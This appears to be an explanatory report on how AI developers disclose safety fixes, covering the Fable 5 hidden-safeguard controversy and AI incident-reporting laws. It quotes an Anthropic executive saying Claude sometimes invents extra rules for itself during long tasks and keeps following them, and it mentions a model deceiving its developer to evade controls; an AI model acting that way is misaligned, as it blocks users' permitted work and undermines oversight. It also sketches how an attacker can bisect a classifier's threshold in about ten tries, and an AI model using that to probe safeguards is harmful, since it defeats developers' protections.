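The developer first has to find these people. Suppose a grader goes through the 3.5 million conversations about medicines from the detection lag, catches 80 per cent of the 7,000 bad ones and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the rest. If each conversation involved a different person, the developer would message about 12,600 people, of whom 5,600 had received the bad advice. The other 7,000 would get a needless warning, which is a small harm compared with a seizure. The search would miss 1,400 affected people, so the developer should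 also put a general notice in the app.

Business customers need to know which versions of the model have the fault, particularly if they have pinned their product to an older one. If the fix will change the model's answers, they also need a substitute and a way to test the new version on their own cases. When the fix is urgent, the notice may have to go out at the same time as the change.

Customers also need to know how a block will appear in their software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Fable 5's tests and safeguards, users of Anthropic's own apps see which model answered when a request falls back to another model. On the company's main API, a blocked request fails by default, and the response gives a general category for the reason. The customer's engineers can retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback. If a clinic had not prepared for this,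 its booking assistant might return empty replies.

Researchers who report a fault need an acknowledgement, a severity rating they can dispute, and the date the fix goes live so that they can test it. They also need to know when they may publish. Publishing before the fix gives attackers a working method, but a developer that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days before publishing. A shorter period may be reasonable for a chatbot that its developer can change overnight.

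### Visible and hidden safeguards

Telling users that a safeguard has blocked their request lets them rephrase it, appeal or use another tool, but it also helps attackers find out what the safeguard allows.

Suppose an attacker can word a request in 1,000 ways, ordered from harmless to openly harmful, and a classifier blocks everything beyond a certain point. If the attacker can see every block, they can find that point in about ten tries by halving the range each time. If the system secretly gives a worse answer instead, they have to judge from the answer whether the safeguard acted. If they judge correctly 70 per cent of the time, they would need about 15 tries at each step to be 95 per cent sure, or 150 in total. The extra tries would give the developer more chances to notice their account. But an attacker who could check the answers directly, for example by running code the system wrote,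 would need far fewer.

A visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin, so that the requests it only just allows are still harmless. Anthropic gave a similar reason for having hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier language models. The last covered work such as building training systems for large models and designing AI chips. Users could see when a safeguard acted on the first three subjects. The safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026).

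Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken its answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it ran, or training a small set of additional weights. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company as expecting the limits to have "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making the model less useful for developing frontier models.

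Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers might ignore the ban. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in advanced chips and language models.

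Researchers noticed the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic stood to gain from a safeguard that hindered its competitors, so outsiders had a particular reason to want to know when it was triggered.

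Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible would not satisfy him. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company agree not to use its top model for this work and that everyone else have access to it.

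On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction on AI development. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The next day Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

### Whether hiding them made them narrower

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust enough takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with "very few false positives". After the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives, which fits this explanation but doesn't show how large the difference is.

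The figures in the original system card don't show what share of flags are mistaken either. Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic includes both correct and mistaken flags. If Fable 5 received 10 million requests a day, the safeguard would flag 3,000. If only 500 of those concerned frontier development, five in six flags would be wrong.

Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The safeguard would weaken about 30 per cent of the answers they received if each sent an average number of requests, or about 3 per cent if each sent ten times the average. Either rate could seriously disrupt a small AI laboratory's work, even though the restriction affects a tiny share of all traffic.

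There is one early report of a possible false positive. Futurism quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's filters were already affecting the firm's work on running models efficiently on graphics chips, which is not among the system card's examples of frontier development. But SemiAnalysis may have run into one of the visible safeguards, and a single complaint can't establish an error rate. Anthropic would have had to grade a sample of flagged requests to find out how many had been flagged by mistake.

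The limits were also only partly secret. The system card listed the subjects and methods, so a rival laboratory knew what to look for, and it had the skills to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. An ordinary engineer was less likely to have read one paragraph in a 319-page document. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* even reported, wrongly, that the documentation did not disclose the restriction.

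Anthropic has since narrowed other safeguards without hiding them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The figures are Anthropic's own and don't cover AI development, but they suggest that the main advantage of hiding a safeguard is a faster launch, since developers can make visible ones more precise later.

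### What hidden limits cost users

Engadget mentions researchers' concern that they had paid for a model that did not do what they expected. The lost time could be worse. Suppose a harmless user loses five minutes to a visible block, because they read the notice and switch to another model, but two hours to a secretly weakened answer, because they look for a mistake in their own work. The hidden safeguard would then waste less time overall only if it affected fewer than one twenty-fourth as many harmless requests as the visible block.

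A researcher might also abandon a good idea without learning that it failed because of the weakened model's code. Outside safety testers could unknowingly test a weakened model and publish results that understate the original model's capabilities. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the later model that was better at AI research than the released version. Readers of test results can allow for such a difference only if someone tells them about it.

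Deliberately weakening a model can also have unintended effects. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic launched a later version.

The episode also damaged trust in Anthropic. In late November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging long machine learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports a denial from Edwin Arbus, who handles Anthropic's product and community communications. He said that Claude sometimes makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. This also happened with Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work. He asked affected users for their session identifiers so the company could investigate.

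Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese report on the dispute, says one of the accusers, the startup founder Pietro Schirano, had built a tool to keep his work away from Claude. Arbus told him that Anthropic did not degrade answers about AI research while the model was running, but had done so for two days in June. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that a chatbot's apology proves little, because chatbots nearly always apologise when accused. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people at the leading edge of AI.

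Anthropic's position was hard to explain because it had deliberately trained Fable 5.2 to be weaker at AI research, at about the level of Opus 5.5. It distinguished this known limit on ability from secret interference with particular requests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* added to the confusion on 27 November by describing the June safeguards as though they were still in force.

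A developer can keep some details secret without misleading users. It can announce that a safeguard exists and tell users when the safeguard acts and on what subject, while keeping the exact threshold confidential. It can also monitor suspicious accounts without warning them, as long as it doesn't secretly make their answers worse. Even for the most dangerous subjects, a refusal is safer than a deliberately bad answer, because a vaccine researcher flagged by mistake might act on the bad answer.

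### When the law requires a report

Incident reporting laws for advanced AI mostly cover events much more serious than the faults that ordinary safety fixes correct. The table summarises three sets of rules.

| Rules | Events that trigger a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
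| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

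The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

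California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

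Suppose the medicines chatbot runs on a model covered by all these rules. If its advice put someone in hospital with a seizure, a company that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report it to the EU, or 10 if the person died. California would probably not require a report in either case. If the company knew of 7,000 bad answers but no serious injury, none of the three would normally require a report. The same is true of most retrained models, new filters and rollbacks, including the withdrawal of GPT-4o's unannounced update. Other laws may still apply, such as European data protection law if a fault exposes personal data.

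China's rules cover more ordinary faults. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies there must promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and report the incident to the authorities.

The European deadlines start when a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The five weeks it took to detect the medicines fault therefore don't count towards the 15 days, and the authorities might not hear about the fault until 50 days after it began. This could reward a company for not looking for problems. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and to give users a way to report incidents.

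Companies also need a procedure for recognising a reportable event. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing companies in late 2025, found no information about serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In a governance framework published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises to assess whether each incident is reportable and to meet the legal deadlines, but it doesn't list those deadlines. Staff handling an incident at night would need the deadlines and the regulators' contact details in front of them.

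The AI Act also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model when necessary and appropriate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. This route is more direct than the export controls the US government used against Fable 5, but a recall would be an extreme response to an ordinary fault.

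### The cost of late notice

In one case of late notice, OpenAI accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but this was reported only in September. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't fix the weakness that allowed it, check which records were seen or warn patients. After three months, it may also have deleted the logs it needs to investigate.

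Australian privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, starting when it first suspects one. The three sets of rules in the table would not clearly have required a faster report unless the access had caused serious harm. A developer should therefore tell the owner of an affected system on the day it recognises the problem, even if it has to correct the details later.

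### What a public notice should contain

A useful public notice would include:

- When the fault began and ended, and which products and versions it affected.
- How many people or conversations it affected, with a range and an explanation of how the developer counted them.
- What users should do now. For the medicines chatbot, that means speaking to a pharmacist or doctor before stopping or restarting anything.
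- What the developer has changed, what users may lose as a result, and how they can appeal or report a mistake.
- How well the fix works and how sure the developer is. For example, the retrained model might have answered all 15 reserved test questions correctly, but it could still fail on up to about 18 per cent of similar questions.
- When the next update will come, with dated copies of earlier versions of the notice.
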